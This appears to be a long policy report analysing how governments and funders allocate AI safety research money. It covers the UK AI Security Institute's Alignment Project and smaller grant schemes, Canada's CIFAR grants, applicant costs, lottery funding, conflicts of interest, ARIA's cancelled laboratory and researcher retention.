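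AISI's researchers judged these bids on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the team's ability to deliver, and a bid had to pass on all five. The deadline was 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to send out results a week later. If ten people had shared 800 bids over those five working days, each would have read 16 a day. Some bids probably came in early, but the timetable left little room for second opinions.

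The AI Security Institute (AISI) invited 101 teams, about one in eight, to write a full proposal. Each team worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who helped improve the question, the methods and the budget. This support is especially useful for people from other fields, such as an economist who has a relevant technique but doesn't know which alignment problems are still open. Helping a team also gives sponsors a reason to want it to win, so AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel.

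Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received awards. At most 7.5% of all applicants were funded, compared with 59% of those that reached the second stage. Most applicants were therefore rejected at the first stage, on the basis of 1,200 words. A funder copying this design should put more reviewing effort into that stage, for example by having two people read each bid separately and keeping any that either of them rates very highly.

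AISI had promised decisions by 19 November but announced them on 20 February. In late November, Irving (2025) posted that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. By February, new partners had added £12 million, enough to pay for about 27 of the 60 projects at the average award. The three-month delay may therefore have been worthwhile for the field, though it was hard on teams that had planned to start before Christmas.

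Successful teams had two weeks to sign a funding agreement, which AISI would not normally negotiate, and AISI expected them to start work within about two weeks of signing. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. Teams typically also have a monthly call with their sponsor and write a final report.

### What happened to the £27 million

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it described the £27 million as money available for alignment research. By August 2026, it said it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, so the fund probably did commit the full amount. Teams will have received less than that so far because AISI pays in arrears.

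It is less clear how much of the total was compute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* seems to give the only published figure, a promise of up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. If the £27 million includes all these credits, the average project got about £370,000 in cash and £80,000 in computing. If the credits were additional, the average was £450,000 in cash. Anthropic also offered computing, so the cash share could be lower than either figure suggests.

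Funders should report cash and computing separately, because some teams, such as theorists, might have no use for cloud credits.

### AISI's smaller schemes

AISI had already run one grant competition and opened another. The Systemic Safety Grants support research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and courts. The Challenge Fund covers AI misuse, human oversight and the security of AI systems.

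| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | November 2024 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1m |
| Applications | Over 300 | Not published | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not published | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | Not published | 60 |
| Success rate | Under 7% | Unknown | Under 8% |

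AISI left most of the reviewing for the Systemic Safety Grants to two bodies within UKRI. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82 and an expert panel assessed those, but AISI made the final choice, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Outside reviewers make a scheme more independent of its funder, but finding one for every two applications takes time, and there may not be enough alignment experts to review 800 applications this way.

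The 20 grants went to projects led by 16 organisations, including Coventry University, Ulster University and a health technology company. One project designs ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents, and another looks at AI agents in judicial decisions. The awards could total at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million fund the government announced in May 2024. BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* reported that more rounds would follow, but AISI's next call was the Challenge Fund, which had different priorities.

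The Challenge Fund had £5 million, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, enough for between 25 and 100 grants. The UK government announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that researchers worldwide could apply. They could do so at any time between March and August 2025, and the AI Security Institute's timetable implied a decision in about eight to ten weeks. A rolling call like this suits a fast-moving field because researchers don't have to wait a year for the next deadline. However, reviewers must judge early bids without being able to compare them with later ones.

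AISI also asked Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. Few applicants will admit that their research would happen anyway, so a better test would be to contact unsuccessful applicants a year later and ask whether they did the work. AISI does not appear to have published the fund's winners. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2025) lists 1 April 2026, eight months after the deadline, as both the start and end date, so the dates may not be real.

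### Canada's safety grants

Canada's federal government pays for safety grants through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and CIFAR runs them. By March 2026 CIFAR had announced 24 grants worth about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the programme's C$27 million.

| Grants | Number | Amount each | Teams that include a Canada CIFAR AI Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | 10 |
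| Solution Networks, 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | At least 1 |
| Alignment projects, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | 3 |
| Social-science Catalyst grants, March 2026 | 8 | About C$125,000 on average | 2 |

Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each of the first Catalyst grants lasts one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers. A team that hires two can spend at most C$50,000 on each, which would leave nothing for other costs. The subjects range widely. Gillian Hadfield, a chair-holder at the Vector Institute, is using debates between AI agents to study how to align them with human values. Another team is designing safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories.

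The four alignment projects are Canada's part of the Alignment Project and also receive computing and expert support. CIFAR may extend them for a second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One year of all four costs C$660,000, so the C$1 million would pay for a second year of only two, even if all of it goes on grants. At C$1.85 to the pound, each grant is worth about £90,000 a year. The average Alignment Project award is five times that, though an award may cover up to two years.

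The programme's funding is most concentrated in its two networks. Their grants, worth C$700,000 each according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*, make up about a third of the money announced. One works on AI systems' bias against dialects and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence.

In April 2026, CIFAR invited bids for up to three more networks, on synthetic content and on AI safety in the Global South. Under the terms set out in Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), each network needs at least one member from Amii, Mila or Vector, and CIFAR excludes proposals that mainly aim to advance a field of study or that offer only a technical solution. These rules favour tools that people can use soon and exclude most theoretical work on alignment.

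CIFAR's first safety grants went largely to people it already funded. All ten of the 2025 Catalyst teams included one of its chair-holders, perhaps because of an eligibility rule, but only two of the eight social-science teams did. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the eight social-science projects, which include experiments on political persuasion by chatbots and a model of AI governance led by Indigenous communities. Changing the subject of the call seems to have brought in more new people than offering many small grants.

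Some researchers still received funding twice. Zhijing Jin, a chair-holder in Toronto, leads an alignment project and co-leads a social-science one. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto has a 2025 Catalyst grant and co-directs the network on courts. A funder that wants breadth should count how many different people it funds as well as how many grants it awards.

### The cost of applying

Open calls also take up the time of the people they are meant to help. Suppose each of the Alignment Project's 800 short bids took a team five working days, including the budget and university approvals, and each of the 101 full proposals took another 15. Applicants would have spent 5,515 days, or about 25 years of full-time work at 220 days a year. At £400 a day, that time would be worth £2.2 million, or 8% of the £27 million fund. Unsuccessful applicants would have done 78% of this work.

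These assumptions are low by the standards of medical research. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's national health research council in 2012. The average proposal took 34 working days. The 3,727 proposals in that round took an estimated 550 years of researchers' time, worth A$66 million in salaries. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding.

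If the Alignment Project's full proposals took 34 days each, the total cost would be £3 million. If all 800 applicants had written full proposals, it would be almost £11 million, or 40% of the fund. Starting with a short bid is therefore the most valuable feature to copy. The estimate would fall to about £1.2 million if the first stage's 1,200 words took two days to write instead of five.

Astralis Foundation, a private funder, keeps the first application short even for large grants. The first form for its 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, should take under an hour for anyone with a project in mind. The call is worth about $10 million, and most of its grants are between $100,000 and $2 million.

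Some of the time spent on a failed bid is still useful, because writing it can improve the idea and the team can send it to another funder. Feedback would make this more likely. AISI gave none to individual applicants who missed the shortlist, although it had already judged every bid against five criteria. Telling applicants which criteria they failed would have taken very little work and helped them decide whether to try again.

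### Reviewer disagreement and partial lotteries

Reviewers are much better at identifying weak proposals than at ranking good ones. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used panel members' scores for proposals to Australia's medical research council to simulate the decisions of different panels. The council had funded 23% of the proposals. In the simulations, 9% were always funded, 61% never were, and 29% were funded by some panels but not others. Roughly six in ten of the actual winners could therefore have lost with a different panel.

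American evidence is less encouraging. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research proposals. Scores for the same proposal were no more alike than scores for different ones. However, all 25 had won funding at their first or a later attempt, so they probably differed little in quality. Agreement would be higher in a pool that included poor proposals.

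Nobody appears to have measured agreement among reviewers of AI safety proposals. Agreement is unlikely to be higher than in medicine, where reviewers have decades of results to draw on. Alignment experts disagree about which problems matter and how to solve them.

Some funders now use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak bids and a random draw decides among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas, and the British Academy began a trial for small research grants in 2022. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of New Zealand applicants, in which 63% supported the draw for Explorer grants but only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant.

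A lottery might also save applicants time. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model applicants who compete by putting more work into their proposals. When few can win, the value science loses to this effort may nearly equal the value of the funded research. With a partial lottery, a proposal only has to be good enough to enter the draw, so polishing it further brings no benefit. This result is theoretical, and a lottery could also attract more applicants.

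Drawing at random from every eligible bid would be a mistake because reviewers' rankings contain information, as the American stimulus grants showed. In the Alignment Project's final stage, the panel could have funded the best 30 of the 101 proposals, rejected the worst 21 and drawn 30 winners at random from the other 50. Running a separate draw for each type of research would have prevented one method from taking most of the places by chance. The draws would also have given evaluators a group of winners and losers who differed only by luck.

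That draw would not reduce the work of applying, because all 101 teams would already have written full proposals. A draw after the short bids would save more work but might eliminate excellent ideas that reviewers had barely looked at. The later draw is safer for large grants, but a draw among good short bids is reasonable for seed grants, and the winners might not need to write a full proposal.

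### Applications written with AI

AI makes it easy to produce a plausible proposal, so funders can rely less on the effort of writing to discourage weak bids. In July 2025 the NIH announced that, from September, it would limit each lead researcher to six applications a year. It explained in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed.

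The limit on bids is easy to enforce, but the ban on AI writing isn't, because no detector can reliably tell a machine's draft from a person's. The limit also doesn't help when more people apply with one bid each. The Alignment Project set no limit in its 2025 round. One person could submit several distinct bids, and a university could submit any number.

AI may also make proposals more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that proposals with more signs of AI writing were closer to work the same agency had recently funded. At the NIH, these proposals were also more likely to be funded. The study can't show that AI caused either pattern, but a safety funder that wants many different approaches should worry about both.

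AISI's sponsor stage offers some protection against applicants who submit text they don't understand, because they have to discuss their methods with an expert for several weeks. A 20-minute call with each shortlisted team would take less time, about 34 hours in total for 101 teams. The funder could then allow applicants to draft with AI, which helps those who don't write English easily, and limit each lead applicant to two bids.

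### Famous applicants and conflicts of interest

An open call doesn't stop reviewers from favouring well-known people. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper under different names. When the named author was a Nobel laureate, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no author was named and 65% when the named author was a little-known researcher. The experiment tested journal reviewing, but grant reviewers have more reason to consider reputation because they are judging whether someone can do the proposed work.

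The AI Security Institute (AISI) made reputation part of the assessment by asking for earlier outputs and evidence of a track record. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it warned career changers that they were less likely to win a grant without this evidence. It would be fairer to judge the 500-word description of the problem without names before looking at the team. Reviewers would still recognise some applicants from their ideas, but unknown applicants would get a first reading on equal terms.

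Yoshua Bengio's roles show how few people are at the centre of this field. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and founded Mila, one of the institutes that nominate chair-holders. In June 2025 he won one of CIFAR's ten Catalyst grants, for a project on monitoring AI agents. He also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund that CIFAR helps to pay for. The AI Security Institute says the board's members "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. In February 2026 the fund gave an award to his non-profit, LawZero, for a safe-by-design system called Scientist AI. In 2024 he became scientific director of the safety programme at ARIA, which also backs the fund.

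None of this shows that Bengio influenced a decision in his own favour. AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage, and the final panel was separate from the research sponsors. He is also one of the world's most cited scientists, so LawZero might well have won under any rules.

But the published rules mainly cover people who judge proposals, and an adviser can help an organisation without judging any. If advisers recommend that a fund prioritise safe-by-design systems, a group that builds such systems has an advantage before the call opens. AISI does not appear to have explained how it handled bids from its advisers' organisations. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile on the non-profit's website, raises a smaller question because it identifies Irving as AISI's chief scientist. It lists no role for him at LawZero, so it isn't evidence of a conflict. A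 published list of who stepped aside from which decisions would resolve such questions.

Barring advisers' organisations from applying would be simpler, but in a small field it would force the funder to choose between good advice and good applicants. As a compromise, advisers could leave the board before the funder drafts any call their organisations might apply to. The funder could also publish the advice it received.

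Company money creates another conflict. OpenAI gave its $7.5 million through Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that helps administer the grant, and says the money let AISI fund more projects that it had already vetted. Paying after vetting is a good safeguard because the company cannot influence the shortlist. However, AISI's rules let every funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, and it isn't public whether any of them did so.

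Another weakness is that AISI decides restrictions on publishing case by case, partly according to which funder is paying. A team that finds a serious flaw in a funder's model should not have to negotiate with that funder over publishing it. The grant agreement could instead guarantee every team the right to publish, with a short delay only if the findings would help someone cause harm. Companies that accept these terms could pay into a common pool but would not score applications.

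### Short projects and a missing second round

AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while projects funded by other partners could last six to 24. It takes months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, so a six-month project suits teams that already have staff. One applicant raised this problem before the deadline, and AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetable, which helps only if the project is long enough. AISI also asked applicants who needed to start in the next financial year to say so in advance, so the short duration probably reflects the government's annual budgets.

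The payment terms also favour large institutions. A team with £1 million for one year spends about £83,000 a month. If AISI pays each month's costs a month later, the host has to cover up to £167,000 at a time. A university can do this easily, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI sometimes makes one payment in advance, and it could do this by default for small organisations.

AISI also ends the grant agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university. This protects the government from paying a host institution that no longer employs the researcher, but it could end a good project. AISI could instead let the grant move with the researcher after checking the new host.

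Plans for an open call can change after they are announced, as happened with the second round. In February 2026, AISI and the UK government announced that it would open that summer. By August, AISI considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. It had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, so some may have kept a team together or turned down other work while they waited.

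AISI has not publicly explained the change. Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons to start a non-profit, and he did not connect his departure to the grants. But a scheme in which senior researchers coach every shortlisted team is vulnerable when they leave.

A reserve list would have limited the damage. Experts had already assessed the 41 full proposals that missed out, and AISI could have funded the best of them whenever more money arrived. Funding ten of them at £450,000 each would cost £4.5 million and require no new applications. For later rounds, a funder should announce a date only when it has the money, or promise a small round every year and enlarge it if partners contribute.

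So far, the schemes have shown that there is demand for safety grants and that a government fund can attract outside money. Neither AISI nor CIFAR appears to have published an assessment of what the grants achieved. The Systemic Safety Grants and CIFAR's first Catalyst grants were due to run for about a year, so most of these projects should have finished by now. Alignment Project teams have to send AISI a final report. AISI could publish these reports, including those on ideas that failed, so that later applicants don't spend public money trying the same failed ideas.

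## Giving a large sum to a single organisation

Open calls suit research that a small team can finish within a year or two. Some safety work needs an organisation that lasts longer and has its own engineers, computers and security. A government can build one itself or pay someone else to run it, and either way one recipient gets a large share of the money.

### When one recipient is the right choice

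The strongest reason to fund a single organisation is secure access to unreleased models. An AI company is more likely to share a model with one organisation whose staff and computers it has checked than with forty universities, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among ten laboratories would be 18% (1 − 0.98^10).

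Some work also needs a permanent engineering team. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a university group often loses its programmers when a grant ends. Good tests can also be expensive to run. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate what a new model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a funder split its testing budget among twenty teams, each could have too little money to test a model properly and so underestimate what it can do.

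Other work doesn't fit well in a university. ARIA planned a laboratory that would keep its models and some of its ideas secret. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), barred universities from hosting the laboratory directly because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Universities could still take part by setting up a separate non-profit.

An outstanding leader is a weaker reason, because the organisation has to keep working if that person leaves or turns out to be wrong.

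### AISI's own laboratory

AISI runs the UK government's main safety laboratory as well as its grants. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is less than £660,000 per technical employee, and the budget also has to cover policy and operations staff. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

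AISI uses its early access to test leading models, and companies also show it some of how they develop them. Its first public overview of the most advanced systems drew on two years of this testing, and the government summarised the overview in the *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. It also published a study of whether people will find AI systems harder to oversee. It is much less clear how often a company has changed a model because of AISI's tests, since companies' exchanges with AISI are largely private.

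AISI's place inside government gives it a direct route to decision-makers. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times reported that AISI also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A university team could have reached the same conclusions, but would probably have waited much longer for a prime minister to quote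 them publicly.

The drawback is that ministers can move the institute or change its priorities. The first visible sign came in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the government broke up AISI's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The move puts AISI closer to the prime minister, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the department's responsibilities would create uncertainty and loss of focus.

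AISI has relied largely on the companies' voluntary cooperation, which also limits what it can do, because they may share less if its findings could lead to legal restrictions. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. In October 2026 the AI minister announced that AISI would help to shape technical standards and that the government would legislate where necessary (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A funder should therefore watch whether companies keep giving AISI early access after it publishes findings that embarrass them.

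### The £18 million laboratory that ARIA cancelled

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe to use. In the original design, an AI system might propose a new way to balance a power grid, along with a proof that its plan stayed within agreed safety limits. A "gatekeeper" would allow the plan only if the proof was valid.

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant, 31% of the programme's budget. The winner would run a new non-profit laboratory from early 2026 to the end of 2027 and develop the machine learning for this design. The laboratory needed strong cybersecurity, a board with a duty to society at large, and at least £3.6 million from other funders.

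ARIA dropped the plan before choosing a winner. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the laboratory was supposed to develop. He told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably reject every applicant. The officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

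The faster general models improve, the sooner a specialised laboratory loses its lead. Suppose the laboratory's system can handle tasks L times as long as general models can, and the length of task that general models can handle doubles every d months. If the laboratory doesn't improve its system, its lead disappears after d × log₂(L) months. An eightfold lead lasts 21 months when d is seven, almost the whole two-year award, but only 12 months when d is four. A laboratory that builds on the latest general models would keep more of its lead, but the funder would then have to ask how much the laboratory adds to a model that others have already paid for.

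Later progress supports Dalrymple's forecast. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann notes that the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software on its own, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. Ammann's second reason for the change is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

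But better general models replace only the laboratory's technical work. ARIA had also wanted to create a non-profit that could handle powerful AI securely and in the public interest, and a more capable model doesn't provide that. If the non-profit itself was a large part of the award's value, ARIA could have kept it and changed its research.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's smaller projects. Some teams are developing a mathematical language for describing complex systems, while others are building software to store and check proofs or to help people review AI agents' output. Social scientists study who should decide which risks are acceptable. Other projects apply the tools, now starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes a rolling call for teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles,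 and a separate team will attack each system they verify.

The change was easier because ARIA had spread the money over separate projects, which it could redirect without closing the whole programme. But the projects had depended on the laboratory. It was originally due to approve the requirements for the proof software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027, and other people now have to do both jobs.

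The cancellation also harmed the applicants. Dalrymple recalls that the decision came close to the deadline of 1 October, so serious bidders had probably written most of a 30-to-50-page proposal. They also needed conditional promises of money from other funders, and ARIA encouraged them to get similar promises from future staff. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing. If five teams each had three full-time people, this would come to more than four person-years of work. Anyone who applied without that support had to cover their own costs. A funder in this position could pay every serious bidder £20,000, which for ten bidders would cost £200,000, about 1% of the money ARIA kept.

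ARIA could have seen the problem earlier, because some of the models that beat Dalrymple's expectations came out before the call opened. In the call, ARIA asked applicants to predict their results while "accounting for generic AI capabilities improvements", but it does not appear to have decided how large those improvements would have to be to make the laboratory unnecessary.

### The Alan Turing Institute

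The Alan Turing Institute had a much broader purpose, as the UK's national institute for data science and AI. EPSRC funds it and more than a dozen universities back it. It received £100 million of core funding in 2024.

The earliest visible sign of trouble at the Alan Turing Institute came in April 2024, when an independent review of its first five years found clear value in its work but also found that its governance structure was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). A funder that receives such a review while arranging a large award can make part of the money conditional on reform.

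Fifteen months later, in July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the institute's board to focus on national security, defence and "sovereign" capability, meaning technology under British control. Another minister, Lord Vallance, defended the request in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), arguing that the institute had to move away from a broad portfolio of projects. Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute agreed in August to do more defence work.

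By mid-September the chief executive, Jean Innes, had resigned and Kyle had lost his post in a reshuffle, but the new direction remained in place. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that employees wanted a complete change of leadership.

A 2026 midterm review found the institute's science excellent but its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers wanted the institute to adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and to bring back outside scientific advice. The verdict on alignment is hard to interpret because the government had changed the institute's purpose less than a year earlier. Research that suited a national centre for data science in 2024 could look badly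 aligned in 2026 even if its quality had not declined.

The institute's position had improved by November, when reviewers found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026). Its new chief executive, George Williamson, argues that Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off access to theirs (Stan, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, 2026). In October the institute advertised for a senior scientist to work on British language models, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year (The Alan Turing Institute, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*).

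Some defence research, such as work on protecting critical systems, would also help with AI safety. But a government that had given the institute a five-year block grant for alignment in 2024 would now be relying on an organisation with different priorities. A contract could have reserved the money for alignment, but it could not have ensured that managers gave the work their attention.

### The Human Brain Project

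The Human Brain Project, one of the European Commission's flagship research programmes, began in October 2013 with a plan to spend €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the human brain on a computer.

The project looked like a broad programme because its money was meant for more than a hundred institutions, but control was much more concentrated. According to a report quoted in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Markram sat on every decision-making, executive and management body and appointed members of the management team. The share of money going to the top tenth of recipients would not have shown this. Funders should also count how many people can reject or end a project.

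Researchers could have seen this from the management structure before any results came in. Trouble first showed openly when the project's leaders removed cognitive and systems neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core project. In July 2014 neuroscientists protested in an open letter that quickly gathered more than 800 signatures, Scientific American reported. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that the signatories also pledged to stay out of "partnering projects", which had to raise about half of the total funding. The project therefore could not simply ignore its critics.

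Markram asked for mediation, and a committee of 27 scientists examined both sides' arguments. All but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the committee criticised the concentration of power in the hands of a few scientists and wanted the project to divide its simulation into smaller tasks. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the project's board voted in February 2015 to dissolve the three-person executive committee. Science|Business's *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that researchers were still waiting for new strategic goals that September.

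The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It did not achieve its founder's original aim of simulating a whole human brain, but it did produce EBRAINS, a collection of shared data and computing tools for neuroscientists. The EU might have built those tools for less if they had been the goal from the start.

### Safeguards to agree before the first payment

A funder can pay a single organisation in stages, as with project grants. Suppose a government plans to give a laboratory £18 million over two years and sees a 40% chance that the work will become unnecessary after eight months. If it pays £6 million for the first eight months, and closing the laboratory would cost £1 million, it can expect to spend £13.6 million instead of £18 million (0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 7).

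Staging could make the laboratory less productive, because good engineers may turn down a job that could end in eight months. If it cut productivity by a fifth, staging would be worthwhile only if a successful laboratory were worth less than about £37 million to the funder (4.4 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2)). Promising staff several months' pay after a closure would reduce this problem. If the promise raised the closing cost to £3 million, the expected saving would still be £3.6 million.

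The funder also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop funding. For a laboratory like the one ARIA planned, the funder could keep a secret set of tasks and have outsiders try the newest general models on them every three months. If those models solved 90% as many tasks as the laboratory's own system in two tests in a row, the laboratory would have to end that line of work or persuade an outside panel that it still had a purpose. Requiring two tests prevents one lucky result from closing a good project. Applicants should see the rule before they bid, and the funder should run the first test before the call opens.

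This rule would be wrong for a body like AISI, whose tests become more important as general models improve. It would make more sense to shrink such a laboratory if companies stopped giving it early access to their models, or if its staff could no longer find serious flaws that the companies had missed.

Independent governance protects the work from its founder and its funder. A board should appoint the director, and outside scientists should be able to criticise the programme in published reports. Neither the director nor the funder should choose all of the board members and outside scientists. The funding agreement could fix the purpose of the award for its full term and require a year's notice and published reasons for any change. Ministers can't easily make such a commitment to a body inside their own department, which is an argument for keeping some safety funding outside government.

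An organisation should also be able to replace its leader without stopping work. Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI in November 2025, but by May 2026 Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist, had taken over and published the revised plan. At AISI, Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer in September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A funder can test this before making an award by interviewing the proposed deputy without the director. The funder should also make sure companies sign access agreements with the organisation, so that access does not depend on one person.

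### New laboratories in Britain and the United States

The UK has continued to fund new AI laboratories. In June 2026 it provided £60 million for laboratories at Oxford and University College London (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). Four months later it announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. This is the closest of these laboratories to safety research, but it will not work on alignment.

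OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money going into it. The credits cost the companies less to provide than their stated value. Like company money in the Alignment Project, they create a conflict of interest, and they could also make the laboratory reluctant to use a competitor's model. The government could reduce this risk by reserving enough of its own money to buy access to other models.

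The US National Science Foundation plans to spend $1.5 billion over ten years on X-Labs, which are independent, full-time teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs that will run their own operations outside traditional institutions. NSF's announcement describes the funding as milestone-based, which is a form of staged payment. Buntz (2026) reports in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* that quantum systems are among the first subjects. It is not yet clear whether any team will work on AI safety. The plan arrived alongside a proposed 55% cut to the foundation's core budget, which will make American science funding more concentrated if Congress accepts it.

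NSF expects the teams to develop technology until private investors are ready to take it over. This suits a new kind of sensor better than a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, because such a test may have no paying customers. A safety laboratory funded on the same terms would need a public body to agree at the start to run and maintain what it builds.

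## Keeping researchers in public and academic posts

A safety programme can choose good people and then lose them to AI companies, foreign universities or new non-profits. Governments usually call their success in preventing this "retention", but they use the word for three different quantities: how many posts are filled, how many of the original holders stay, and how many stay because of the award.

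A programme can lose a fifth of its people every year and still keep all its posts full by replacing them. The share of award holders who stay is therefore more informative than the share of posts filled, but it doesn't show what the award achieved. If a government gives 100 researchers £500,000 each and 90 are still in their posts five years later, some of those 90 might have stayed without the money.

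| | Would have stayed anyway | Stayed with the award | Gain | Cost per person gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders had few tempting offers | 85 | 90 | 5 | £10m |
| Holders had many tempting offers | 50 | 90 | 40 | £1.25m |

A programme can have a 90% stay rate whether its awards persuaded researchers to stay in public and academic posts or went to people who would have stayed anyway. A funder can even raise the rate by choosing people who never wanted to leave, but then the award retains almost nobody. The money also pays for research, so a small gain in retention doesn't make the programme a failure. But a government that justifies its spending by retention has to estimate how many people would have stayed without the award.

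### Canada's chairs and its share of the elite

Canada mainly reports how many posts it has filled. The number of AI chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 143 in May 2026. But at least ten of the 126 people who held chairs in 2024–25 had left the programme by May 2026, so at most 92% stayed. Some of the ten may have retired or remained in Canada without a chair.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked chair-holders whether they had considered similar positions elsewhere. It found that 61% had considered a position abroad, including 21% who had also considered one in Canada. Another 19% had considered only the CIFAR post. This suggests many chair-holders could have left, but considering a job is much weaker evidence of that than turning down an offer.

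The survey also seems to have missed the people who matter most for retention. It appears to have covered only current chair-holders, which would leave out anyone who had already left. The published answers mention only positions at institutions, so a professor tempted by a company in Toronto might have answered no. A more useful survey would include former chair-holders and ask who had received a written offer, from whom, and what would have made them accept it.

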